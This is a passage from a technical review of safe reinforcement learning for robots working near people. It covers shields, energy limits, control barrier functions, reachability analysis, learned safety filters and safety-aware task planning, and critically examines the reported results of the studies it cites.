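In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used SARA's limits for a different purpose. They installed a two-armed robot on an electric motor production line in Pohang, South Korea. It inserted and soldered cables for 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence, while workers came up to load parts and collect finished motors. It completed 108 motors, and 322 of its 324 insertion-and-solder operations succeeded. The system's learned parts were trained to copy human demonstrations or to correct the gripper's position from camera images, and none used reinforcement learning.

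During production, the team used a neural network instead of the SARA shield. The network estimated from laser scanner data which parts of the space around the robot contained a person or an object. The robot stopped if something entered its working area and slowed to 70% of normal speed if something was in a surrounding zone 0.3 to 0.6 m wide. When the team replayed data from ten motors, this system added 9% to production time, compared with 23% for a rule that stopped the robot whenever the scanner detected anything within 0.2 m of the table.

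Kim and colleagues then applied SARA's energy limits to the recorded movements. The right arm's peak energy was 0.295 joules and the left arm's was 0.167. Both are below the limits for a blunt impact on the hand, arm or chest, but above the 0.11-joule limit for the face. The team considered a blow to the face unlikely because the robot's tools stay below 1.2 m, which is under the average head height. They also suggested slowing the robot to about 43% of normal speed, which would bring the right arm almost exactly to the face limit.

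This analysis assumes a blunt surface and free contact, but one arm carried a soldering iron. For contact with a metal edge, SARA's limit at the chest is 0.2 joules in a free impact, which the right arm exceeded, and 0.02 joules in clamping, which both arms exceeded several times over. Protection against clamping relies on the robot having already stopped when someone reaches into its working area, and this depends on the neural network. No energy limit covers burns. Kim and colleagues describe the monitor as a research prototype, not a certified safety system. The study is good evidence that a fenceless robot can stay productive around workers, but five hours is far too short to measure how often it would hurt someone.

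### When the assumptions fail

Each assumption behind these guarantees can fail. Someone who stumbles or grabs at a falling part may move faster than either shield allows for. At 3 m/s, a person covers 0.6 m in the 0.2 seconds the arm in the earlier example takes to brake, so a gap of 0.42 m would be 0.28 m too short.

The arm also has to follow the trajectory that the shield computed. Thumm and Althoff assumed that it does so exactly. SARA allows for a bounded error, and engineers can determine the bound by testing the controller. This assumption is probably the easiest to meet, because engineers can measure a robot arm much more thoroughly than they can measure a person.

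The hardest assumption to meet is that the person's position is known. The earlier experiments used motion tracking or took the position directly from the simulation. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) used cameras and neural networks instead. One network finds 13 body joints in the images, and another predicts where they will be over the next 0.4 seconds and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction.

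The networks' estimates of uncertainty aren't reliable, so the team corrected them with *conformal prediction*. They ran the networks on recordings not used in training and divided each error by the uncertainty the network had predicted. They chose a factor at least as large as 99.99% of these ratios. For example, if the factor for the hand is 6 and the network predicts an uncertainty of 2 cm, the shield treats the hand as being anywhere within 12 cm of the predicted point.

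The team then estimated how often the robot would touch someone while making a movement the shield had approved. They placed the failed predictions from the test recordings at random positions around a simulated robot about 265 billion times. Collaborative robots commonly aim for performance level d in ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems. This level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

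| How the shield predicts the person | Median volume | Contacts in simulation | Upper bound on failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any direction at up to 2 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 0 | 0.16 |
| Networks, one factor for the whole body | 0.413 m³ | 0 | 0.02 |
| Networks, separate factors for each joint and time | 0.090 m³ | 4 | 0.95 |
| Networks without the correction | 0.011 m³ | 24,722 | 16,100 |

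The third version, which the team recommends, reserves 7.6 times less space for the person than the constant-speed model and just meets the requirement. The second version has the lowest bound, but its largest volumes are about twice those of the constant-speed model, so it would sometimes stop the robot unnecessarily. The last row shows that trusting the networks' own estimates of uncertainty would be dangerous.

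The result depends heavily on the test conditions. The simulated person was in the robot's path for only 2.3 minutes per hour. If the risk grows in proportion to that time, someone who stayed in its path the whole time would face about 25 failures per million hours, well over the requirement. The team also removed test data where a body part moved faster than 2 m/s, so the bound does not cover a sudden lunge. The calibration recordings showed one person and the test recordings another, and the calculation assumes that future users move like them. Even between these two people, the true position was outside the predicted region 1.6 times in 10,000, above the intended 1 in 10,000.

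A second check looks for images and movements unlike the training data. When it finds any, the system keeps using its previous prediction, which the 99.99% figure does not cover. In the simulation, this check caught only 2 of the 436 failed predictions.

Processing delay is also a problem. It was about 66 milliseconds on a powerful desktop computer, long enough for a hand at 2 m/s to move 13 cm, and the team has not yet established a guaranteed maximum. A low failure rate would not be enough for certification either, because the system has only one processing channel and the standard requires further safeguards, which can include redundant hardware. In trials with a real arm, the robot always stopped before the operator could reach it.

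### What the policy doesn't learn

A shield can prevent the policy from learning to avoid unsafe actions. In the gripper example, suppose projection changes 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s and the robot receives a good reward. If training credits that reward to the policy's original choice, it reinforces 0.8 m/s as much as it would 0.5 m/s, so the policy doesn't learn to stop choosing the higher speed. The finished robot then depends on its shield for every such movement. If the tracking system loses the person, the robot has no learned caution to fall back on.

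Thumm and Althoff trained their policy in this way, yet it learned to go round the person. Their shield brakes the arm, and the policy loses a point for every step that doesn't reach the goal, so each stop lowered the return. The policy could learn to avoid stops without any information about what was safe. This only works if the shield's correction lowers the return. It also teaches the robot to avoid delays, which is not quite the same as avoiding people.

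Krasowski and colleagues describe two other remedies. The engineer can credit the reward to the action the robot actually carried out. This suits SAC better than PPO, because the corrected action didn't come from the current policy. Alternatively, the engineer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the shield intervenes, which improved performance in their pendulum and quadrotor tests.

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) reports a test in which the penalty was much harder to use. In a Safety Gym task with moving obstacles, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention did not change how often the shield intervened. A penalty of 0.1 made the robot avoid interventions above all else, and its performance collapsed. Penalties for harm have the same tuning problem, but it is less dangerous here because a badly chosen weight makes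 the robot less useful while the shield still prevents collisions.

The three researchers therefore tried to correct actions earlier. Their system checks a whole action, including the braking at the end, before the robot starts it. If the action might lead to an emergency stop, the system either tries random alternatives until one passes or looks for a safe point on the way to the original target. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to reach a target near a moving person. With the ordinary shield, the trained policy caused an emergency stop in 2.5% of steps, or about ten times in a full 400-step episode. Both correction methods reduced this to about 0.25%, with little or no loss in performance. Limiting interventions with a PID-controlled multiplier did not produce a policy that was both capable and rarely interrupted.

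Smoother movement is a benefit, since sudden braking is unpleasant for people and hard on the robot. But the early correction is a second shield that acts before the first, so fewer emergency stops don't mean that the policy itself has become safer. In this experiment, the policy could hardly have learned to avoid people's hands, because it observed only the distance to the person's head.

A policy that often needs correcting is less of a problem if the shield is always on, because the two then form one system and the corrections mainly slow the task down. It matters more when the shield's assumptions fail or when the policy has to plan ahead, since a robot that can't tell which situations lead to a stop will keep getting into them. To avoid this, the policy needs to recognise the edge of the safe states before reaching it.

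## Teaching the policy the boundary of safe states

The boundary that a policy has to recognise comes before the harm itself. Suppose a robot arm needs 10 cm to stop from 1 m/s and is moving at that speed straight at a person 5 cm away. Unless the person moves away, the arm will hit them whatever it does next. Control theorists therefore distinguish the *failure set*, the states in which the harm is already happening, from the *unsafe set*, which also includes every state from which the robot can no longer avoid failure.

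*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) shows that a failure can become unavoidable well before it happens. In one simulated task, a robot arm must lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one run, the red blocks did not fall until step 28, but their fall was already unavoidable at step 14, when they began to tip. A penalty for fallen blocks would therefore reach the robot 14 steps after it could no longer prevent the fall.

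### Control barrier functions

The rule behind ContactRL's energy shield came from a *control barrier function*, a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative on the safe states. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require that in every state the robot has at least one action that satisfies

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function that is zero at zero, often a positive constant times $h$. The inequality lets $h$ fall quickly far from the edge, where $h$ is large, but not at all at the edge, where $h$ is zero. Under mild smoothness conditions, a robot that starts in a safe state and always satisfies the inequality stays safe. If a disturbance pushes the robot over the edge, the same inequality forces $h$ to rise, which brings the robot back.

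For a one-dimensional example, suppose a robot must stay at least 0.2 m from a person who is standing still. With $x$ as the distance between them, $h = x - 0.2$. If the robot approaches at speed $v$, then $\dot h = -v$, and with a constant of 2 per second the condition becomes

$$v \le 2\,(x - 0.2)$$

The speed limit is 1.6 m/s at a distance of 1 m, 0.6 m/s at 0.5 m and zero at 0.2 m. A shield that enforces this limit with the smallest possible correction doesn't intervene on a robot approaching at 1 m/s until it is 0.7 m away. The shield then slows the robot smoothly, and one second later the robot is 0.27 m away.

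A larger constant lets the robot keep its speed for longer, but it then has to brake harder. With a constant of 20, the limit would not affect a robot moving at 1 m/s until it was 0.25 m from the person. The arm that needs 10 cm to stop would then stop 0.15 m away, inside the margin. The mistake is to treat speed as something the robot can change instantly. An engineer can avoid it by using a smaller constant or a barrier that accounts for speed and acceleration.

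If the person may also move toward the robot at up to 1.6 m/s, the condition becomes $v \le 2(x - 0.2) - 1.6$. The robot may then approach only when it is more than 1 m away, and at 0.5 m it has to back off at 1 m/s or faster. At the edge of the safe set, it would have to retreat at 1.6 m/s or faster. If it can't, no available action satisfies the condition there, and $h$ is not a control barrier function for that robot. Showing that the robot can always respond fast enough is much harder than measuring a distance.

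### CBF-RL

A shield that enforces a barrier can still leave the policy ignorant of it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, try to prevent this by using the barrier twice during training. A filter corrects any velocity that breaks the condition, adding just enough movement away from the obstacle. The policy also receives an extra reward term that depends on the velocity it proposed:

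$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min\bigl(\dot h_{\text{policy}} + \alpha h,\; 0\bigr) + \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v_{\text{policy}} - v_{\text{safe}} \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right) - 1$$

The first part is zero if the proposal satisfies the condition and otherwise negative by the amount of the violation. The second part is zero if the filter changed nothing and falls toward −1 as the correction grows. In the example with the constant of 2, a robot 0.3 m from the person may move at up to 0.2 m/s. If the policy proposes 1 m/s and $\sigma$ is 0.5, the two parts are −0.8 and about −0.92. The policy loses reward for the unsafe proposal even though the filter made the actual movement safe.

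Yang and colleagues also prove that the barrier condition, which assumes continuous time, holds approximately in a simulator that advances in small steps, with an error that vanishes as the steps shrink. The proof applies to filtered movement in a simplified model where the robot follows velocity commands exactly, so it doesn't cover the network running without the filter.

In a navigation test, a simulated point robot had to reach a goal past randomly placed obstacles. The team compared four ways of training it, each in 1,000 random layouts:

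| Training | Success with filter at run time | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it. Without the filter, it did worse than the policy trained with no barrier. The policy trained with both the filter and the reward did far better, but its failure rate still rose from 1.0% to 7.3% when the team switched the filter off.

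Most of what the policy learned seems to come from the reward. The difference between 92.7% and 91.9% is small enough to be chance in 1,000 tests. When the team added random disturbances to the robot's movement, the gap grew (91.7% against 87.6%), so the filter may help the policy cope with uncertainty. The filter also prevented violations during training and sped up learning. The policy trained with neither the filter nor this reward is a weak baseline, because its own reward subtracted only 1 point for a collision and gave up to 20 points per step for progress toward the goal.

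The team then trained walking policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real robot without a filter. In an obstacle course, the barrier was the distance to the nearest obstacle. A camera located the obstacle, and the software treated it as a cylinder. The robot changed its velocity to avoid obstacles even when following its commands would have made it hit them. It then climbed stairs with 14 cm risers by sensing only its own joints and body movement.

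On stairs, the barrier kept the swinging foot from hitting the next riser. The robot climbed stairs 30 cm high, while a policy trained without the barrier caught its feet and stumbled. Training also rewarded foot heights suited to the next stair and penalised force on the swinging foot, so the barrier may not explain the whole difference. Yang and colleagues present these hardware tests as demonstrations and give no success rates. None of the tests involved a person.

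### Actions that stay within the constraints

The boundary can also be part of the action space, so that the policy has no way to choose a movement across it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, develop a method of this kind called ATACOM. It starts from constraints of the form $c(s) \le 0$, where $s$ is the state, and turns each into an equation by adding a *slack variable* $\mu$. In its simplest form this is

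$$c(s) + \mu = 0, \qquad \mu \ge 0$$

In the one-dimensional example, the slack is the distance left before the robot reaches its 0.2 m margin. All combinations of state and slack that satisfy the equation form a surface, the *constraint manifold*. Moving along this surface keeps the equation true. The policy's output selects a combination of the directions that run along the surface at the current point, and ATACOM converts that combination into a movement command.

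Far from a constraint, the robot's actions are almost unchanged. Close to one, the same policy output produces much less movement toward it, but the robot can still move sideways. A correction term pulls the robot back to the surface when the time steps make it drift. Even random exploration therefore respects the constraints, as long as the model of the robot is accurate. Any standard learning algorithm can train the policy. The method also compensates for the measured velocity of people.

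A person's shape is hard to express as a constraint. A body can be covered with spheres, but the number of distances to compute grows quickly. The team instead used a *learned distance field*, a network that takes a point in space and a person's posture and estimates the distance from that point to the body. Several points on the robot must each stay more than a set distance from the body. The network also gives how the distance changes as a point moves, which ATACOM needs to compute the permitted directions.

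In simulation, a two-armed TIAGo++ robot learned to deliver a cup upright beside a person whose movements came from motion-capture recordings. It averaged 9.2 collisions over 2 million training steps. At 30 steps a second, the rate in the team's other arm tasks, that is about one collision every two hours. This rate is low for a robot that is still learning, but far too high for training beside a real person.

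The team then tested the trained policies on a real TIAGo++. When the robot reached for objects on a shelf, it succeeded about 90% of the time and never collided. In 25 further trials, it had to deliver a cup, filled with sugar instead of water, while a person looked at a phone and reached for something on the same table. It succeeded in 96% of these trials and never collided, and the minimum distance averaged 18.5 cm. The team describes this as 100% safety, but 25 trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 11%.

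These trials also relied on motion capture to locate the person, and the team says the method needs perfect perception and accurate control of the robot. ATACOM stays active after training, so the results don't show what the policy would do without it.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) later proved that bounded disturbances lead only to bounded constraint violations. They also used ATACOM to keep training a policy on a real air-hockey robot, whereas earlier work had only run policies on hardware that were already trained. But the proof assumes that the constraints are suitable. For example, a constraint on distance alone would allow an arm to be 5 cm from a person even if it couldn't stop in time.

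*Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends ATACOM to constraints that the robot learns during training. This makes the policy harder to learn, because each change in the constraint also changes the movement that a given policy output produces.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi value

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the unsafe set from a description of failure and a model of how the robot moves. The engineer first defines a margin $\ell(s)$ that is negative in the failure set and positive elsewhere, such as the distance to a person minus the smallest distance allowed. The value of a state is the lowest margin the robot will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

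$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(s_t)$$

*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a robot in a state with a negative value as "doomed to fail despite the best efforts". For the arm at the start of this section, the margin can be the distance to the person in metres. At 30 cm, the arm can stop with 20 cm to spare, so the value is 0.2. At 5 cm, the margin is still positive, but the value is −0.05 because the arm would travel 5 cm too far.

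The value satisfies an equation that relates each state to the next:

$$V(s) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Bigr\}$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The robot's lowest future margin is the smaller of its current margin and the lowest margin it will meet after choosing its safest action. Because this value depends only on the worst moment, good moments can't make up for a bad one as they can in an ordinary return, which adds up rewards.

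For simple systems, a computer can solve the equation on a grid of states. With 100 points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid has a trillion points. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about six dimensions. The state of a seven-jointed arm has fourteen, a position and a velocity for each joint.

Beyond that, a neural network can approximate the value. Training uses a discounted version of the equation:

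$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\,\min\Bigl\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V(s')\Bigr\}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes repeated updates converge to a single answer. The algorithm trains a network to estimate the value, much as SAC trains one to estimate the return. It tries actions, compares the network's estimate with the right-hand side, and reduces the difference. It also trains a *safety policy* that picks the action with the highest value. A filter can then use the task policy while the value is well above zero and switch to the safety policy when it gets close to zero.

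### Spills and other harms that are hard to model

No one can easily write an equation for the moment when sweets begin to slide out of a bag. Nakamura and colleagues therefore learn the margin and the robot's model of its surroundings from camera images. Their *latent safety filter* uses a *world model*, a network that compresses images into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts how an action will change it. The method has four steps:

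1. Collect recordings of the robot, including failures, and train the world model on them.
2. Label the images that show a failure, and train a classifier to recognise failure from the latent state. Its output serves as the margin.
3. Train the value network and the safety policy on futures that the world model predicts, so the robot doesn't have to cause more spills.
4. At run time, predict the result of each proposed action and switch to the safety policy if the value is too low.

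In the task with the red blocks, a block fell in 20% of 50 runs with the filter, down from 36% without it, and all the remaining runs with the filter succeeded. A filter based on the expected risk of failure did worse. With a strict threshold, blocks still fell in 22% of runs, and the robot left the task unfinished in another 70%.

The team also tested the method on a real robot arm that lifted an open bag of Skittles. They trained it on 1,000 recordings of random movement, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of spills. An intentionally poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those 4 runs lost only one sweet. The filter didn't hinder a good policy, which lost one sweet in 15 runs with or without it.

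The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours but failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. A kitchen contains many such variations. The filter can only protect against outcomes that the world model predicts, and someone has to record unsafe examples for it to learn from.

When a scene is unfamiliar, the world model may wrongly predict a harmless future. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), this makes the filter too optimistic, and it can miss even the kinds of failure it was trained to detect. The filter can also be too cautious. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) shows one that prevents a spill by switching fully to the safety policy, which also stops the robot from lifting the bag. A gentler, barrier-style correction needs accurate values in the states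 the task policy visits, but the value network learned mostly from the safety policy's cautious behaviour.

Some of the error comes from the value network itself. Nakamura and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car with only three state variables, for which they could compute the exact answer. The safety policy that used images avoided a collision from 240 of the 250 starting states where one was avoidable, and a network with direct access to the car's position and heading avoided it from 246. Nakamura and colleagues therefore say their method has no formal guarantee.

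### Running without the filter

Yang and colleagues give two main reasons for removing the filter after training. First, a real robot's estimate of its own state is noisy, which can make a filter correct the wrong thing, whereas a policy can learn to act safely on noisy observations. Second, a humanoid has little computing time for running a filter.

The argument about computing time looks weak. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) ran a barrier filter on another humanoid, the Unitree H1. Each calculation took about 0.35 milliseconds, less than 15% of the time available.

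Their experiment also shows that a policy can still violate limits often after being trained to avoid them. Training had discouraged the H1's walking policy from exceeding its joint position and torque limits by ending episodes early when it did. Without the filter, the policy still violated limits 3.14 times a second in simulation and 10.04 times a second on the real robot. The filter reduced these rates to zero and 0.80. Almost 90% of the violations on the real robot without the filter involved torque, which the training had covered. The higher rate on the real robot shows that a policy can become much worse at staying within limits when it moves from a simulator to hardware. These limits mainly protect the robot, so the rates don't measure how often it would hit someone.

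The violations that remained with the filter all involved joint speed, and a second version of the filter produced slightly more of these than the policy alone. On simulated uneven ground, the constraints sometimes conflicted, so no action satisfied all of them. The guarantee then no longer applied, and the robot had to fall back on damping its joints or following the policy with limited torque.

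A further weakness of a filter with a learned boundary is that nobody has proved the boundary is in the right place. Oh and colleagues tested how much this matters on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and pillars, using a learned value and safety policy in two filters. The first relied on the value alone. It allowed some violations during training, though fewer than either of two methods without a filter. The second simulated each proposed action followed by the safety policy, and accepted the action only if the car came to a safe stop. It had no violations in either task over five training runs, because the simulation could catch the networks' errors before they caused a collision. Near people, the same check would need a reliable model of how a person might move.

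Oh and colleagues also prove that a permanent filter doesn't lower the best return a safe policy can achieve, provided the filter blocks every unsafe action and no safe one. Such a filter never changes a safe policy's actions, so the learning algorithm can still choose that policy. The proof requires the same filter during training and afterwards. Real filters also block some safe actions, so they may still reduce performance somewhat.

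Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, extend this argument to games between two robots. They trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make a four-legged robot fail, and kept it on while the robot learned to play and afterwards. In simulated matches on a 5.2 by 3 m field, their method had a higher win rate than eight other safe learning methods. They also tested the robot against a human opponent. Under the rules, a collision is the fault of whichever player is moving faster toward the other, so a win doesn't rule out contact.

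For robots near people, it is probably better to keep the filter and also teach the policy the boundary. In CBF-RL's navigation test, the barrier reward made a large difference only when the filter was off, so it mainly serves as protection if the filter fails. That protection is only partial, because if the camera data gives the wrong position for a person, both the filter and the policy will rely on it.

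## Choosing which task to do next

Shields and barriers check how a robot moves, but a robot can pass every check and still choose its tasks badly. Suppose a person is working at the left end of a table, and the block nearest the gripper is under their hand. The arm reaches for the block, the shield stops it, the hand shifts a little, and the arm reaches again. The robot never touches anyone, but it gets little done, and the person has to work with an arm repeatedly moving toward their hand.

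The choice of task also determines how often the robot relies on its shield, because each approach to a person's hand gives a tracking error another chance to matter. The camera-based shield of Thumm, Frei and colleagues stayed within its failure limit only for a person who was rarely in the robot's path. A task planner that sends the arm to the other end of the table makes the robot rely on the shield less often, without changing the shield itself.

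Worst-case checks are too conservative for choosing the next task. A shield only has to cover the time the arm needs to stop, often a fraction of a second, whereas a pick may last five seconds. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s crosses a metre-wide table in about 0.6 seconds, so over a whole pick the person's reachable set covers the table and every block counts as unsafe. Methods for choosing tasks therefore mostly use probabilities and leave worst-case checks to a lower-level motion planner or shield.

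### Learning to avoid the busy part of the table

Liu and colleagues' task planner learns from how much replanning its choices cause. The motion planner below it uses RRT*, a search that grows a tree of random joint positions until it reaches the goal. Checking one position of the arm for collisions takes 25 microseconds, which is fast enough to monitor the path constantly and replan only when necessary. If the person blocks the goal, the motion planner stops and reports a failure. The team had found that replanning at a high fixed rate lengthened the gripper's path, because the gripper kept changing direction, and made the planner fail more often, because it had less time for each search.

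The task planner receives a simplified map of the table, a grid of 10 by 10 cells with three layers. The first layer has a 1 in each cell that still holds a block. The second has a −1 in the cell where the person's left arm is, and the third does the same for the right arm. Every other entry is 0. The map always has 300 entries, however many blocks remain. It leaves out heights and shapes, which the motion planner handles.

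The policy outputs a position, and the robot takes the block nearest to it. The output is a position because a list of blocks would shrink as the work proceeds. In principle, this also lets the policy handle a different number of blocks than it was trained on.

After each choice the policy receives the reward

$$r = \alpha_0\,[\text{block cleared}] - \alpha_1\,[\text{position blocked}] - \alpha_2\, c - \alpha_3\, d$$

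Each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The number $c$ counts the new paths the motion planner had to find, $d$ is the distance from the chosen position to the block, and the four $\alpha$s are fixed weights. The following example uses weights of 10, 5 and 1 for the first three terms and omits the distance. A block beside the person's hand that needs four new paths on average, and is blocked three times in ten, is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 − 4 = 1.5. A block at the free end of the table that needs one new path and always succeeds is worth 9.

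The policy learns to keep away from the person's arms because failures and replanning reduce its reward, even though the reward doesn't measure contact or distance to the person. Thumm and Althoff's shielded policy similarly learned to go around a person because stopping lowered its reward. The weights need tuning, as with any penalty, but a bad choice here mainly makes the robot inefficient, since the motion planner still avoids the arms.

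Liu and colleagues trained the policy with PPO in simulation. The numbers of failures and new paths levelled off after about 800 episodes, or about 4,800 picks if the robot cleared all six blocks in every episode.

The team then compared the trained planner with three fixed strategies, running each 20 times with the same motion planner. One strategy picked blocks at random, another followed a fixed order, and the third, which the team calls logical picking, took a block that was free at that moment. The trained planner had the fewest failed picks and needed the fewest new paths. Logical picking is the most informative comparison because it already avoids blocks under the person's hand. The trained planner probably did better by anticipating which blocks would still be free when the gripper arrived. Twenty runs is a small sample, and the team reports no significance test.

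In training, the simulated arms stayed around one part of the table during each episode. In a further test, they moved uniformly at random over the whole table. The fixed order did worse than before, while the trained planner did about as well. The planner's result is a little surprising, because no part of the table was safer than another in the long run. The planner may have been keeping away from wherever the arms were at the time.

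The team also ran the planner on a Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints. A person kept changing where they worked, and the robot chose blocks outside the area they were using. This demonstration did not include a count of failures, so the numerical evidence for the planner comes from simulation.

The planner has two main limits. First, all its tasks are identical and can happen in any order, which is rarely true of assembly or cooking. Liu and colleagues suggest combining the planner with logic programming to handle tasks that depend on each other. Second, the simulated arms ignore the robot, so the planner could not learn that its choices affect where a person goes. In addition, the map is a snapshot, so it can't show whether an arm is passing through or has settled down to work.

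### Learning from the safety system's slowdowns

An engineer can get a similar training signal from the safety system itself. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (Faroni, Spanò and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that doesn't require knowing the robot's exact safety settings. The people who program a robot's tasks often don't know these settings, because risk assessment happens separately and manufacturers may hide the details. The robot first does its tasks in random order and records where it is, where the person is, where each of them is heading, and how far the safety system has reduced its speed. A network then learns to predict the average speed reduction for each possible next task, and the robot picks the task with the smallest predicted reduction.

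Suppose a move takes 4 seconds at full speed. If the safety system would allow 40% of full speed on the left and 90% on the right, the move takes 10 seconds on the left and 4.4 on the right. Faroni and colleagues also tried a version that simulates random sequences of later tasks to look further ahead. In their experiments on picking and packing boxes, both versions significantly reduced the time per work cycle.

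This method uses supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, and it needs to know which step the person is working on. Its main advantage is that it leaves the safety system unchanged, so a wrong prediction wastes time but doesn't reduce safety. However, the robot learns to avoid slowdowns rather than people, so if a safety zone is too small, the robot will learn to favour tasks just outside it.

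### The probability that a whole skill finishes safely

A reward combines safety with speed and other goals. Ascari and colleagues instead estimate each skill's safety separately from the reward, in a method called Probabilistic Option Shielding. It builds on an earlier type of shield that uses logical rules to calculate the probability $p(s,a)$ that the next action is safe. The earlier shield covers only the next action, so it can miss dangers that appear later.

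Let $q(s,o)$ be the probability that option $o$, a skill that runs until its own stopping condition is met, finishes safely when it starts in state $s$. If it runs for $T$ steps, every one of them has to be safe:

$$q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,p(s_0,a_0)\; p(s_1,a_1)\cdots p(s_{T-1},a_{T-1})\,\bigr]$$

The expectation averages over everything that might happen during the skill. If a skill takes ten steps and each is 98% safe, the whole skill is safe with probability $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. A robot that looked only one step ahead would estimate a 2% risk each time and miss the overall risk of about 18%.

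Nobody can list every way a skill might unfold, so the method splits off the first step. The robot takes action $a$, which is safe with probability $p(s,a)$, and arrives in a new state $s'$. With probability $\beta(s')$ the skill stops there, and nothing more can go wrong. Otherwise it continues, and its chance of finishing safely from that point is $q(s',o)$. Together this gives

$$q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,p(s,a)\,\bigl(\beta(s') + (1-\beta(s'))\,q(s',o)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

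In the ten-step example, the skill always stops after the last step, so $q$ is 0.98 at that step. One step earlier it is 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.96, and ten steps from the end it is 0.82 again.

The expectation still depends on how the surroundings change, but the robot can learn it from experience. After each real step, it computes the right-hand side for the state it reached and moves its estimate part of the way toward the result. Suppose the estimate for a state is 0.90. The robot takes a step that is 98% safe, the skill continues, and the estimate for the next state is 0.85. The result is 0.98 × 0.85 = 0.833, so with a step size of 0.1 the estimate drops from 0.90 to 0.893. A table can hold the estimates when there are few states, and a neural network can otherwise.

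Ascari and colleagues prove that the recursion has exactly one solution if every skill ends within some fixed number of steps, which a time limit on each skill ensures. The solution doesn't depend on how often the task planner chooses each skill, so data from an older planner can train the estimates for a new one.

Multiplying the steps' chances of success assumes that their risks are independent once the path is known. Near people, the risks may share a cause. For example, if a camera loses track of a hand, every remaining step becomes more dangerous. For ten steps with a 2% risk each, the true chance of finishing safely could be anywhere from 80%, if no two failures coincide, to 98%, if they always do.

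### Discouraging a risky skill without forbidding it

The shield multiplies the planner's probability of choosing each skill, $\Pi(o \mid s)$, by that skill's estimated safety and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$\Pi^{+}(o \mid s) = \frac{q(s,o)\,\Pi(o \mid s)}{\sum_{o'} q(s,o')\,\Pi(o' \mid s)}$$

Suppose the planner has no preference between a skill that is 82% safe and one that is 99% safe. The new probabilities of choosing them are 0.82/1.81 and 0.99/1.81, so the robot still chooses the riskier skill about 45% of the time. The overall chance of a violation falls only from 9.5% to 8.7%. If the planner would otherwise choose the riskier skill 90% of the time, perhaps because it is quicker, the robot still chooses it 88% of the time.

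The rule therefore discourages risky skills and forbids only those with an estimated safety of zero. An engineer who wanted a firm limit could remove every skill with an estimated safety below, say, 95% and make the robot wait if none remained. The robot's safety would then depend heavily on the accuracy of the estimates near that threshold.

Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent had to reach a goal using four skills, each of which moved it to the next intersection in one direction. At school time, pedestrians stood on the shortest route. The sensors had no noise. A violation ended the episode without a reward, so ordinary training also taught the policy to avoid violations.

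On the larger map, only two of the five comparison methods reliably reached the goal. One was PPO with no safety mechanism, the other used a Lagrange multiplier, and both chose among the same four skills. When the safety estimates and the policy trained at the same time, the new method had 87% fewer violations over all of training than plain PPO and 83% fewer than the multiplier method. In tuning runs, the multiplier method had about 770 violations at the chosen setting, so an 83% cut would still leave roughly 130.

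The agent committed almost no violations when its safety estimates were trained beforehand. But this count seems to leave out any violations it committed while collecting data for those estimates. For a real robot, that data would have to come from a simulator or from running its skills with no one nearby.

The other three methods, including the one-step shield, never learned to reach the goal on the larger map. Another of the three subtracted a penalty for each violation, and in the tuning runs it earned nothing at any penalty from 0.1 to 1, even though reaching the goal was worth 1. Every method learned the task on a smaller map, where the agent had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action, so a late attempt to brake could fail. On that map, the new method had 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield when it learned its estimates during training, and 98% fewer when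 it had learned them beforehand. This is good evidence that judging a skill as a whole helps.

These percentages probably overstate what the method would achieve near people. On the larger map, the robot has perfect sensors and nothing moves at random, so a route either runs into a pedestrian or doesn't. Each skill's true safety is therefore zero or one, and the shield forbids the unsafe skills once its estimates are accurate. Around a person, many skills would be between 82% and 99% safe, where the reweighting has little effect. The shield also acts only when the robot chooses a skill, so the robot would still need a separate check for someone who reaches in halfway through one.

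### Subgoals and imagined movements

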